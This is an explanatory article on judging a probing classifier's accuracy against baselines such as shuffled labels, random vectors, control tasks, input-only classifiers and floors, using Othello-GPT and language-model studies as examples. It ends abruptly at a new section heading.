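# How to judge a probe's accuracy against random, untrained and memorising models

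## What a probe measures and what its accuracy is compared with

Probing is a method for finding what information a neural network holds in its internal computations. A researcher runs inputs through a trained network, records the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and trains a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from those numbers. The earliest studies date from 2015 and looked for grammatical and semantic properties in word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in language software. Researchers have since probed translation systems, language models, image classifiers and networks trained on board games. Neuroscientists do much the same when they decode a stimulus from recordings of nerve cells.

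A probe's result is usually an accuracy, which is hard to interpret on its own. Belinkov (2021), in the survey *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that such a score has no fixed meaning until someone works out how well simple facts about the input already predict the property. Readers need to know how the same probe would have scored if the network had not learned the property. Nobody can run exactly that experiment, because there is no copy of the network that differs only in this respect. Researchers instead use substitutes such as shuffled labels, random numbers and networks with random weights. These substitutes remove different things, so a claim that passes a comparison with one can fail a comparison with another.

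### Othello-GPT

In the best-known test case, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on transcripts of the board game Othello (*Emergent world representations*, 2022).

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs flip to that colour. Suppose the game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, the four central squares. Black plays C5, which traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. White then plays C6, which traps the same disc on the diagonal between C6 and E4 and turns it white again. The transcript of these moves is "C5, C6", which doesn't mention D5 even though the disc there has changed colour twice.

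The network, Othello-GPT, receives only game transcripts and is trained to predict the next move. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. It has eight layers and, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), 25.3 million parameters. Li and colleagues trained one version on championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On held-out games, the random-play version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time.

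The legal moves depend on the state of the game, meaning the current board and whose turn it is. A program that kept track of the board would find them easily. The probe is meant to test whether Othello-GPT does something similar.

### Training and testing the probe

After each move in the transcript, each layer of Othello-GPT computes a vector of 512 numbers, called an activation. To build a probe, a researcher picks a layer, runs the network on many games and stores that layer's activation after each move. An ordinary Othello program replays the same games and labels each activation with the true contents of every square. The researcher then fits the probe on part of this data and scores it on the rest, keeping the network's weights frozen.

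A linear probe computes softmax(Wx), where x is the activation, W is a matrix of learned weights and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. For one square with three possible labels (black, white, empty), W holds 512 × 3 = 1,536 weights. Each score is only a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in x. A small neural-network probe adds a hidden layer and computes softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The hidden layer lets the probe combine the numbers in x in ways that a weighted sum can't.

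*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that Li and colleagues needed nonlinear probes to recover the board, so the probe may have computed the board instead of the network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) removed much of this doubt by replacing the labels black, white and empty with mine, yours and empty, as seen by the player whose turn it is. On the same network, a linear probe's accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to above 99 per cent. To convert "mine" to "black", a probe must combine the owner of a disc with whose turn it is. A linear probe can't do that with a weighted sum, but the two-layer probe could.

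How the data is split between fitting and testing can also affect a probe's accuracy. Li and colleagues pooled pairs of activation and square, then randomly assigned four-fifths to fitting and one-fifth to testing. Neighbouring positions from one game share most of their discs, so this split can put near-copies in both sets. Nanda and colleagues tested on 1,000 whole games held out from the probe's training, and Garg, re-running the experiment, also split by game. The choice seems to make little difference for Othello-GPT, since probes tested on whole unseen games still score very high. It could matter more with less data. *MetaOthello* (2026), which trains transformers on variants of the game, uses the usual modest setup of 64 three-way linear classifiers, fitted and validated on 100,000 sequences.

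Every probe score therefore depends on four things, which Belinkov lists separately: the network, the data used to train it, the probe, and the data used to train and test the probe. A comparison is clean to the extent that it changes only one of them.

The lowest baseline is a probe that always answers "empty", which needs no network. Li and colleagues give 52.95 per cent for this guess in a passage about error rates, but a footnote in the same paper puts its error at 47 per cent. The board starts with 60 empty squares and loses one per move, so over the first 59 moves of a full game an average of 30 of the 64 squares, or 47 per cent, are empty. The constant guess is therefore right about 47 per cent of the time and wrong about 53, which agrees with the chance accuracy of 46 per cent in Garg's re-run. Nanda and colleagues used a slightly better guess, the most common content of each square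 at each move number, which also needs no network, and reached 61.8 per cent accuracy.

### What counts as a world model

People care about probe accuracy mainly because it bears on a larger claim, that a network contains a world model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the term a testable definition. The definition starts with a world W, here a game in progress. An observation function α turns the world into the network's input, which for Othello-GPT is the sequence of moves. The network f maps that input to an output. Cutting the network at some layer splits f into f₁, which maps the input to a space Z of activations, and f₂, which maps those activations to the output.

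The space Z contains a world model M if there is a simple function g from Z to M, and a simple function φ from W to M, such that

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

for every state w of the world. In Othello, M is the contents of the 64 squares, φ amounts to looking at the board, and g is the probe. The equation compares two routes to the same answer. On one route somebody looks at the board. On the other, somebody writes down the moves, runs them through the first layers of the network and applies the probe.

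The function g must be simple because an unrestricted function could do the whole computation itself. Its success would then show only that the input held enough information to reconstruct the board and that f₁ had not destroyed it. Researchers therefore fix the permitted class of functions beforehand, for instance linear ones. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also require, for a world model to count as learned, that no equally simple function of the raw input gives the same result. In this stricter sense, a world model is a representation of the state that the network computed rather than received ready-made.

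The definition requires the network only to represent the current state, not to simulate the effect of a move. It also does not require the later layers to use M, which would be a separate, causal condition. Since hardly any network computes anything perfectly, the two sides of the equation need only agree to a good approximation. How good depends on context, and a network that satisfies the definition approximately may be using a mixture of a world model and cruder rules of thumb. A probe score well below perfect can therefore still be evidence for a world model if it is far enough above the right baseline.

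Accurate prediction is not enough to show that a program has a model of a game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a program could easily predict the next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, so a computer can easily store the table. Two orders of play that lead to the same position have separate entries, and the program computes nothing about the position when it looks them up. Someone who tested only its predictions could not tell it from a program that kept track of the board, but the three researchers see no use in saying that it has a model of the game.

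### Null baselines and alternative baselines

The comparisons fall into two groups. One is the null baseline, in which the relation under test is absent by construction. If a researcher shuffles the labels, for example, the activations have no relation to their new labels, so the probe's remaining score comes from label frequencies, chance and the probe's own flexibility. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out the general method as a hypothesis test. The researcher keeps the network's architecture but disrupts the mechanism to be explained, for instance by randomising weights or shuffling labels, then applies the same method to a family of such null models and compares the real score with the distribution of theirs. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) uses a simpler version and reports each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe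 with shuffled targets, so 100 per cent means no better than the control. The control takes the true physical state as its input rather than activations, so one control serves every network in the study.

An alternative baseline tests a specific rival to the explanation that the network has a world model. The rival might be that the probe reads the answer off the list of moves, or that the network has stored its training games. The researcher builds a system in which the rival explanation is true and measures the probe's accuracy on it. If the probe scores as high on that system as on the real network, its score on the real network gives no reason to prefer the world model to the rival.

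A probe can beat a shuffled-label baseline and still owe its accuracy to something other than the property it is meant to detect. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) looks for signs in a language model's activations that the model has memorised a text. A probe trained to tell one memorised string from one control string scored 1.000 on every model in the study, but it did so by learning the tokens (words and pieces of words) of the two strings. A comparison with shuffled labels would not expose this mistake, because the tokens really do separate the strings and the probe would easily beat that baseline. The study tests for this rival explanation directly by leaving one text out of the probe's training and then testing the probe on that text.

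### Memorisation by the probe and memorisation by the network

"Memorisation" names two rival explanations in this field, and they call for different remedies.

A probe memorises when it stores the labels of its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observe that if a representation preserves everything in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. For example, a part-of-speech probe can identify the word "table" from its vector and output the noun label it saw in training, even if the network has no representation of nouns. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) estimates the size of this effect by comparing the probe's accuracy on words from its training data with its accuracy on similar words it was not trained on. A linear probe on Othello-GPT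 can memorise little this way, because it has only 1,536 weights per square and random games seldom repeat after the opening.

A network memorises when it stores its training sequences and reproduces them. Li and colleagues tested Othello-GPT for this by removing from the training data every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. The network trained on the remaining games made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time on games it had never seen. This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT does not rely purely on stored sequences, but few other networks have been tested this way.

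A probe can memorise without the network having done so, and the reverse is also possible. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applies five standard probes to image classifiers that had already memorised corrupted labels before anyone fitted a probe. Holding data out of the probe's training does not control for the network's memorisation. That requires sequences that were absent from the network's training, since a game left out of the probe's training can still have been in the network's. The term "held-out" alone does not specify whether a study excluded the data from the probe's training or the network's.

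The table sets out the main comparisons as they would apply to Othello-GPT.

| Comparison | Type | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Null | Activations, probe, label frequencies | The link between each activation and its label |
| Random vectors | Null | Labels, probe, length of the vector | All information about the moves |
| Control task | Alternative: the probe memorises | Activations, probe, a fixed label for each input type | Any rule behind the labels |
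| Input-only | Alternative: the answer is already in the input | Moves, labels, kind of probe | The network |
| Untrained network | Null | Architecture, moves, labels, probe | Everything that training changed |
| Memorising model | Alternative: the network memorises | Architecture, training on games, labels, probe | The ability to predict new games |

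## Shuffled labels, random vectors and control tasks

### Chance and majority rates

"Chance" accuracy can mean several different numbers. An Othello square has three possible labels, so guessing uniformly at random is right a third of the time. Guessing each label as often as it occurs is right with probability p₁² + p₂² + p₃², where the p's are the label frequencies. If 47 per cent of squares are empty and the two players' discs are equally common, that comes to 36 per cent, while always answering "empty" is right 47 per cent of the time. A probe that finds nothing useful in the activations does best by always giving the most common label, so that label's frequency is the right baseline for accuracy.

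Some studies report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of accuracy. For a yes-or-no property, this is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A probe with no information gets 0.5, even if one class is much larger than the other.

### Shuffled labels

To build a shuffled-label baseline, a researcher permutes the labels among the probe's training examples without changing the activations, then refits the probe. The new probe's accuracy on held-out examples with their true labels should fall to about the majority-class rate.

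One shuffle isn't enough, because random labels still push the probe towards some direction in activation space, and that direction can partly line up with the real property by luck. The researcher repeats the shuffle, say 99 times, and compares the real score with all the shuffled scores. If labels and activations were unrelated, the real score would beat all 99 only about once in 100 tries.

The baseline also depends on which examples exchange labels. Suppose a network trained on Othello only counted moves. A probe on its activations would still beat a baseline that shuffled labels across all positions, because the board fills up as the game goes on. If the researcher exchanges labels only between positions with the same move number, a probe trained on the shuffled labels can use the count too, and its accuracy rises towards the 61.8 per cent that Nanda and colleagues got from the move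 number alone. Counting alone would not explain a score above this stricter baseline.

### Random vectors

The second null baseline keeps the labels and replaces the activations with random numbers. Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, used it on ten tasks about English sentences, such as predicting a sentence's length or the tense of its main verb. They represented each sentence either by an average of GloVe vectors, which are the same for a word wherever it occurs, or by a vector from BERT, a language model whose word vectors depend on context. For the baseline, they drew a new random vector for each sentence with as many entries as the real one, because a longer vector gives the probe more chances to separate the labels by luck.

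Random vectors of GloVe's size gave an AUROC between 0.499 and 0.501 on every task, averaged over 50 runs. Real GloVe vectors scored 0.948 on sentence length, but 0.502, no better than random, on detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. This is expected because the average of a sentence's word vectors is the same whatever the word order.

A vector with random entries can still carry information in its norm (its distance from the origin). When Klubička and Kelleher randomised the entries of each GloVe vector but rescaled it to its original norm, the probe still scored 0.548 on sentence length. The score fell to 0.500 only when they randomised the norm as well.

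The accuracy of a random-vector baseline also depends on how often the researcher draws the vectors. If an item gets a fresh vector each time it appears, the probe can't use the vector to identify it. If the item keeps one vector throughout, the probe can memorise a label for that vector, even though its numbers mean nothing. Memorised labels help on the test set only if the same items appear there. In *Probing with Noise*, the test sentences had vectors that the probe had not been trained on, so memorising the training sentences did not help.

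*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) instead gave each distinct word one random vector, used wherever the word appeared. Most words in a test set also occur in the training set, so a probe can label many of them correctly by memorising them. In the same paper, looking up each English word's part of speech in a dictionary built from the training labels gave the right answer 86 per cent of the time. A "random vector" baseline can therefore measure chance in one study and memorisation in another.

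### How much a linear probe can memorise

How much a linear probe can memorise depends mainly on d, the number of entries in each activation, and n, the number of training examples. Suppose the property is yes-or-no and the labels are coin tosses. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many of the 2ⁿ possible labellings a linear classifier can reproduce without a mistake. If the points are in general position, meaning that no d of them lie on a common plane through the origin, the number is

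C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)].

Cover and Efron give the same count for the sign patterns that n linear inequalities in d unknowns can satisfy. Four points in a plane, for example, have 16 labellings, and a line through the origin can separate 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of them. Half of all labellings are separable whenever n = 2d, because the bracket then contains half of a symmetric row of binomial coefficients.

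Dividing C(n, d) by 2ⁿ gives the probability that n − 1 coin tosses produce at most d − 1 heads. This probability drops quickly around n = 2d. A linear probe on Othello-GPT's activations, which have 512 numbers each, can perfectly fit about 99 per cent of random labellings for 950 points, half for 1,024 points and about 1 per cent for 1,100 points. The large-number approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of NYU lecture notes, gives the same figures.

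Cover's result applies only to perfect fits, but probes usually have far more than 2d examples. For a probe fitted by least squares, a short calculation gives the training accuracy on random labels. The probe can fit any labels exactly when n is at most d, as noted in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels* (2022), so the calculation is needed only when n is greater than d.

The vector y contains the labels, +1 and −1 in equal proportions, and the rows of the matrix X contain the activations. The fitted values are ŷ = Hy, where H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ. This matrix is a projection, so H² = H, and its diagonal entries add up to d. If no example is very unusual, each diagonal entry is close to h = d/n.

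The probe gets example i right when yᵢ and ŷᵢ have the same sign, that is, when their product is positive. The product is

yᵢŷᵢ = Hᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Hᵢⱼyᵢyⱼ.

The first term, about h, is the effect of the example's own label on its own fitted value. The sum is noise from all the other labels. Its mean is zero because the labels are independent. Its variance is the sum of the squares Hᵢⱼ² over the other examples, which equals h − h², because H² = H makes the squares in row i add up to Hᵢᵢ. Since the noise is a sum of many small terms, it is roughly normal, and the training accuracy is about

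Φ(h / √(h(1−h))) = Φ(√(h/(1−h))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For d = 512 this gives:

| Training examples (n) | h = d/n | Accuracy on the probe's training data | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 84% | 50% |
| 5,120 | 0.10 | 63% | 50% |
| 51,200 | 0.01 | 54% | 50% |

The last column stays at chance because a new example contains no information about a label set by coin toss. *Learning curves for Soft Margin Classifiers* likewise notes that a linear classifier can fit up to 2d random labels perfectly and still be wrong half the time on new ones. The 84 per cent in the first row is lower than Cover's result might suggest because least squares minimises squared error rather than the number of mistakes. A probe trained to reduce mistakes directly would score somewhat higher on its training data.

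The formula depends on the activations only through d. Two networks with 512-number activations will therefore give about the same training accuracy on random labels, whatever either has learned, provided the activations vary in all 512 directions. That accuracy depends on the probe and the amount of data. A linear probe fitted to tens of thousands of Othello positions can gain only a few percentage points on its training data by memorising random labels, and nothing on new games, so this kind of memorisation can't explain an accuracy above 99 per cent.

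Many studies have much less data. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of four language models to tell correct medical answers from incorrect ones. They had 800 training examples and activations with between 2,304 and 4,096 entries. When there are more entries than examples, a linear probe without a penalty on its weights can usually fit every label perfectly, even if the labels are shuffled, so only the score on held-out facts is informative.

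### Control tasks and selectivity

Holding out examples stops a probe from benefiting from memorisation only if the test items are new, and words in a text often repeat. Copies of a training point use none of a linear classifier's capacity, as *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) notes, so only the number of distinct items matters. If a probe can recognise the word "the", it needs to store only one label to get thousands of occurrences right.

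Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random, drawing the tags in their usual proportions. In their example, "the" and "ran" both get tag 10 and "dog" gets tag 15, in every sentence where they occur. Because the labelling is random, no network can have learned it beforehand. A probe can learn it only by identifying each word from its activation and storing the tag. The highest possible accuracy is the share of test words that also occurred in the probe's training data, plus the share that did not but that the probe guesses correctly.

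The two researchers then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested it on ELMo, a language model that computes word vectors from context in two layers. These are their results for the first layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
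| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. The small gain on the real task may therefore come from better memorisation. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real task, so most of the larger layer's capacity was unnecessary. Dropout, a common way to restrain a network by randomly switching off units during training, did not help. It lowered the selectivity of a probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4.

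Selectivity can also change how one compares layers. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Accuracy alone suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech slightly better. However, that layer is closer to the input, so the probe may have found it easier to identify the words there. Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the work, says that this only reopens the question of which layer is better.

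Selectivity is harder to compare across tasks, because it depends on the difficulty of the control task as well as on how much the probe can memorise. In a second experiment, Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify each word's grammatical parent in the sentence. For the control, they assigned each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 per cent on the real task and 93.0 on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. The control score may be higher just because storing one of three rules per word is easier than parsing, so the result doesn't show that ELMo lacks grammatical information.

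Control tasks also need input types that recur, which is hard to arrange in Othello. Whole transcripts hardly ever repeat, so if each had a random label, the labels learned in training would be of almost no use at test time. Assigning a random label to each last move instead would give only 60 types. If the last move is easy to read from the activation, a linear probe with 512 inputs could learn all 60 labels, and selectivity would be close to zero. This low selectivity would not count against the board probe, because the last move alone doesn't determine the whole board.

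### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the best solver of a control task is a pure memoriser. It is a table that returns the stored label for any word in the training data and the most common label for any other word. It has no learned weights, and its accuracy is

1 − (share of test words not in the training data) × (error rate of always guessing the most common label).

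If 5 per cent of the test words are new and guessing the most common label for them is wrong 85 per cent of the time, the table scores about 96 per cent. The control task also removes the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. Choosing a probe for high selectivity favours one that is bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorising, since knowing a language involves memorising its words.

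They also argue for using the most accurate probe available, however complex. If T is the property and R the activation, the information that R carries about T satisfies

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activation, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average log loss when it predicts the property from the activation. A probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound, so a weak probe underestimates how much information the activation contains about the property.

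This argument proves too much, because if a network gives every sentence a different set of activations, a perfect probe could recover the sentence from them and then work out anything that follows from it. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence and conclude that a perfect probe would teach us about language rather than about the network. They suggest studying how easily a probe can extract a property, but do not say how to measure that. For world models, the definition in the previous section already limits the probe to simple functions, so the most accurate probe is not necessarily the right one.

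Their point about memorisation is stronger. A probe with a control accuracy of 92.8 per cent was able to store labels for most words, but in the real task it may have learned a general rule instead, if that was easier. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to run another test, such as scoring the probe only on words absent from its training data.

*Pareto Probing* measures both the simplicity and the accuracy of probes, to avoid having to choose between them. In one version, the researchers train a probe on shuffled labels and take its accuracy on those same training examples as its complexity, so a probe that can memorise more noise counts as more complex. In a second version, they shuffle the words as well as the labels, so that the probe can't use the structure of real sentences to help it memorise. Unlike Hewitt and Liang, they shuffle labels separately for each occurrence of a word and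 score the probe on its training data. For a least-squares probe on balanced yes-or-no labels, the formula above estimates the first measure.

The researchers then train 50 probes of different sizes on each kind of word vector and plot real accuracy against complexity. The probes that no other probe beats on both counts form a frontier, and the area under it summarises how much accuracy the vectors offer at each level of complexity. On a full parsing task in English, the area was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText (word vectors that ignore context) and 0.39 for the fixed random vectors. Since the random vectors only identify each word, BERT clearly offers something beyond word identity, while fastText offers little more.

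On part-of-speech tagging, simple probes did about as well as complex ones, and on some languages BERT had no advantage over fastText, because the task was too easy to separate them. When simplicity was the only criterion, a code that only identified each word seemed to hold more grammar than BERT with the weakest probes. Measuring a probe's capacity is useful, but it can't make up for testing a property that the probe can mostly predict from single words.

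### Choosing the best layer

Researchers often probe many layers and report the best one, which raises the score a probe can reach by luck. The medical study by Mishra and colleagues shows this effect clearly. They tested their probes on answers written in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial. They probed every second layer of each of the four models, for a total of 60 layers.

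With shuffled training labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, close to the expected 0.5. But the best layer for each combination of model and style scored between 0.497 and 0.622, with an average of 0.557. On a test set of 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the AUROC of an uninformative probe has a standard deviation of about 0.04. The top score, 0.622, is three standard deviations above chance and would look convincing on its own, but it is the highest of about 240 scores. The highest of 240 independent random scores would typically be almost as far above chance.

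The study also picks the best layer for the real labels using the same held-out facts as for the final score. This hardly matters for textbook answers, where the average is 0.775 with real labels and 0.539 for the best layers with shuffled ones. For clinical notes the averages are 0.631 and 0.578, so the margin is 0.13 over chance but only about 0.05 over shuffled labels. The comparison is rough, because the study reports some of its results on a larger set of answers and does not specify which set it used for the shuffled probes.

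When Mishra and colleagues chose each model's layer from its textbook results alone, the average drop from textbook answers to the other three styles grew from 0.095 to 0.160. Some of the difference may be real, because different styles may be easiest to read at different layers. The rest arises because the 0.095 figure used layers picked after seeing the test results.

A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing the layer on one set of examples and reporting the score on another. If there is too little data for that, they can instead repeat the whole search with each set of shuffled labels and compare the best layer's score on the real labels with the best score from each shuffled set. The same applies to any other setting chosen by its test score, such as probe size. The correction is tiny for Othello-GPT, because the network has only eight layers and luck moves the accuracy by a few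 tenths of a percentage point on a test set of 50,000 positions.

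## What can be read from the input without a network

A probe can beat shuffled-label and random-vector baselines simply because the property is easy to predict from the input. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe on a language model's activations identified which of ten emotions a text described with 63.6 per cent accuracy. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 10.6 per cent, about chance. But a classifier given only which words each text contained scored 54.6 per cent. Word choice could therefore account for 45 of the 54 percentage points by which the probe beat chance.

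That classifier is an input-only baseline, a probe of the same kind trained on the raw input or on simple counts from it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes one for a probe that detects unsafe prompts. Each prompt becomes a list of numbers, one per word in the vocabulary, that record how often the word occurs, with less weight for words found in most prompts (TF-IDF). A logistic regression then learns one weight per word, as the probe learns one weight per entry of the activation. The study also tries pairs of neighbouring words, short sequences of characters and prompt length alone, and compares the probe with the best of these.

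### When a world model counts as learned

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require this comparison before they call a world model learned. With f₁ as the first layers of the network and g as the probe, no function h of the input x, drawn from an equally simple class, may satisfy

h(x) = g(f₁(x)).

If g is linear, for example, h must be linear too. When such an h exists, the world model can already be read from the input, so finding it in the activations is weak evidence about what the network computed.

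A table of how often words occur near each other already contains a rough linear model of many facts, including geography. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers the explanation that how often two place names occur together depends mainly on the distance between the places. Linear probes can therefore easily decode coordinates from word embeddings, which summarise these counts. A network that received the counts as input could have a map of the world in its activations without having computed one.

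A language model, however, receives a sequence of words, and a prompt that names one city doesn't contain the counts, which describe the model's training text. The example therefore supports a slightly different rival explanation, that the model learned which words go together but nothing more like a map. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests this by rerunning published analyses with static word embeddings, which ignore context, in place of a language model's activations. The static embeddings also passed the controls, such as keyword baselines, that the original studies had used to rule out an explanation based on words.

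The condition is hard to apply if it depends only on whether h exists. If the input represents each place name by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, a linear function can assign any coordinates to any name, acting as a lookup table. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg raise a similar problem with the full co-occurrence vectors, which are so long that some linear function of them would almost certainly fit any world model of moderate size. They consider the geography example interesting only because it holds for the few directions in which the counts vary most. So a researcher has to fit h on some inputs and test it on others, as with any probe.

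### Empty squares, placed discs and flipped discs

In Othello one can work out exactly which parts of the board are easy to read from the input. Let x(t, s) be 1 if move t was on square s, and 0 otherwise. Outside the four central squares, which start full, a square is occupied exactly when

Σₜ x(t, s) = 1.

Whether a square is occupied or empty is a linear function of the input, so Li and colleagues did not probe for that alone. Their three labels, black, white and empty, still include this easy distinction.

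Othello-GPT also identifies the empty squares very early. Nanda and colleagues probed it just before and just after its first attention layer, which brings in information from earlier moves. The probe's accuracy at telling empty squares from occupied ones rose from 76.8 to 98.9 per cent.

The colour of a disc when a player places it is nearly as easy to read. Black makes the odd-numbered moves, so summing x(t, s) over odd t gives 1 if Black placed a disc on s. The rule fails after a forced pass, when one player has no legal move and the other moves twice in a row. Baldwin notes in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* that this happens occasionally in random games. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the baseline should number the moves backwards from the latest one. Unless someone has passed, the player about to move didn't place the latest disc, so that disc is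 "yours", the one before it was placed as "mine", and so on.

No fixed weighted sum of the moves gives the current colours of the discs, because the effect of a move depends on the colours of the discs in its path, which depend on earlier flips. In the opening C5, C6, for example, White's move flips the disc on D5 only because Black's move had just turned it black.

A rule that ignores flips gets every empty square right, and every disc that still shows its original colour. Garg trained a classifier on whether each square had been played, by whom and how many moves ago. It was right on 80 per cent of all squares but only 64 per cent of occupied ones. The empty squares, about 46 per cent of the total, raise the average.

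The same arithmetic can estimate a probe's accuracy on the discs alone. In Garg's re-run, a linear probe for black, white and empty scored 74.5 per cent. If it got all the empty squares right, it got only 53 per cent of the discs right, little better than a coin toss. The linear probe for mine, yours and empty scored 98.6 per cent, or 97 per cent on the discs under the same assumption.

Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for discs that now show a different colour from the one they were placed with and for discs that don't. Both figures are needed because a probe that always gave the opposite of the original colour would be right on every changed disc. Garg reports only overall accuracy for the probes, but this is enough for a rough lower bound on the linear probe's accuracy on changed discs. The flip-ignoring classifier for mine, yours and empty misses 19 per cent of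 squares, so changed discs must make up at least about that share. Even if all the linear probe's errors, 1.4 per cent of squares, fell on changed discs, it would still be right on about 93 per cent of them. The nonlinear probe for black, white and empty has an overall accuracy of only 89 per cent, so it could be wrong on about half of the changed discs.

Nanda and colleagues also probed directly for which discs the latest move had flipped. Few discs flip on any one move, so a probe that always predicted "not flipped" would have high accuracy. They instead used the F1 score, which combines the share of actual flips that the probe detects with the share of its predicted flips that are correct. The score rose from 75 per cent in the first layer to 97 per cent in the sixth.

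### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Garg turns the input-only baseline into a scale. The researcher first picks some restricted information O, such as the placement of discs without flips, and calls the best score that anyone could get from O the floor. The ceiling is the best possible score from the full input I, and the difference between them is the headroom. For a numerical property T, scored by R² (the share of its variance that a prediction explains), the floor is

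ρ²_O = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T).

The ceiling ρ²_I has the same formula with I in place of O. If the probe scores R²_H, it recovers the share

U_H = (R²_H − ρ²_O) / (ρ²_I − ρ²_O)

of the headroom. For labels such as the contents of a square, Garg uses accuracy instead of R². The ceiling in Othello is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board.

The table gives results for three floors, each of which adds information to the one before.

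| What the baseline uses | Floor: black, white, empty | Share recovered by linear probe | Floor: mine, yours, empty | Share recovered by linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Also the last four moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear probe for black, white and empty looks moderately successful against the first floor but scores below the last. Part of that drop occurs because the last floor, 0.80, comes from boosted decision trees, which are more flexible than a linear probe. With a linear baseline, as the "learned" condition requires, the floor is 0.76 and the share of headroom recovered is −0.07, so this probe still does no better than disc placement. The probe for mine, yours and empty recovers more than 90 per cent of the headroom with either baseline.

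A floor depends on how much the baseline computes from the input, and there is no natural point at which to stop adding computation. Garg notes that a baseline with rules of thumb for flips would score higher than 0.80, and one that simulated flips fully would reach the ceiling. The researcher has to exclude the computation that the network is supposed to have learned from O, and should choose O before seeing the probe's score.

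The ceiling is useful when a probe's score falls on new data. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies whose true effects differ by an unknown amount. When the data became noisier, the R² of a probe for the studies' total precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because that amount was harder to estimate from the input. The share of headroom recovered was 0.78 before and 0.82 after, so the lower R² does not by itself show that the network's representation got worse.

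For language models the ceiling is usually unknown, and Garg sets it to 1. A floor alone can still change how we interpret a result. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes to read the coordinates of places from Llama-2, a language model. For places around the world, a baseline that used only short sequences of letters from each name reached an R² of 0.61, while the probes reached 0.88 on the smaller version of the model and 0.91 on the larger. For places in New York City, many of which have a borough or number in their names, the spelling baseline reached 0.33 and the probes 0.22 and 0.36, so the probes' scores give no evidence of a map of the city.

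Testing on a different kind of input can also remove such cues. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. On statements about which of two numbers is larger, a baseline given only the wording was right 99 per cent of the time. But when Garg trained that baseline on number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 49 per cent, about chance. The published probes, trained and tested the same way, scored 97 per cent.

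### Conditional probing

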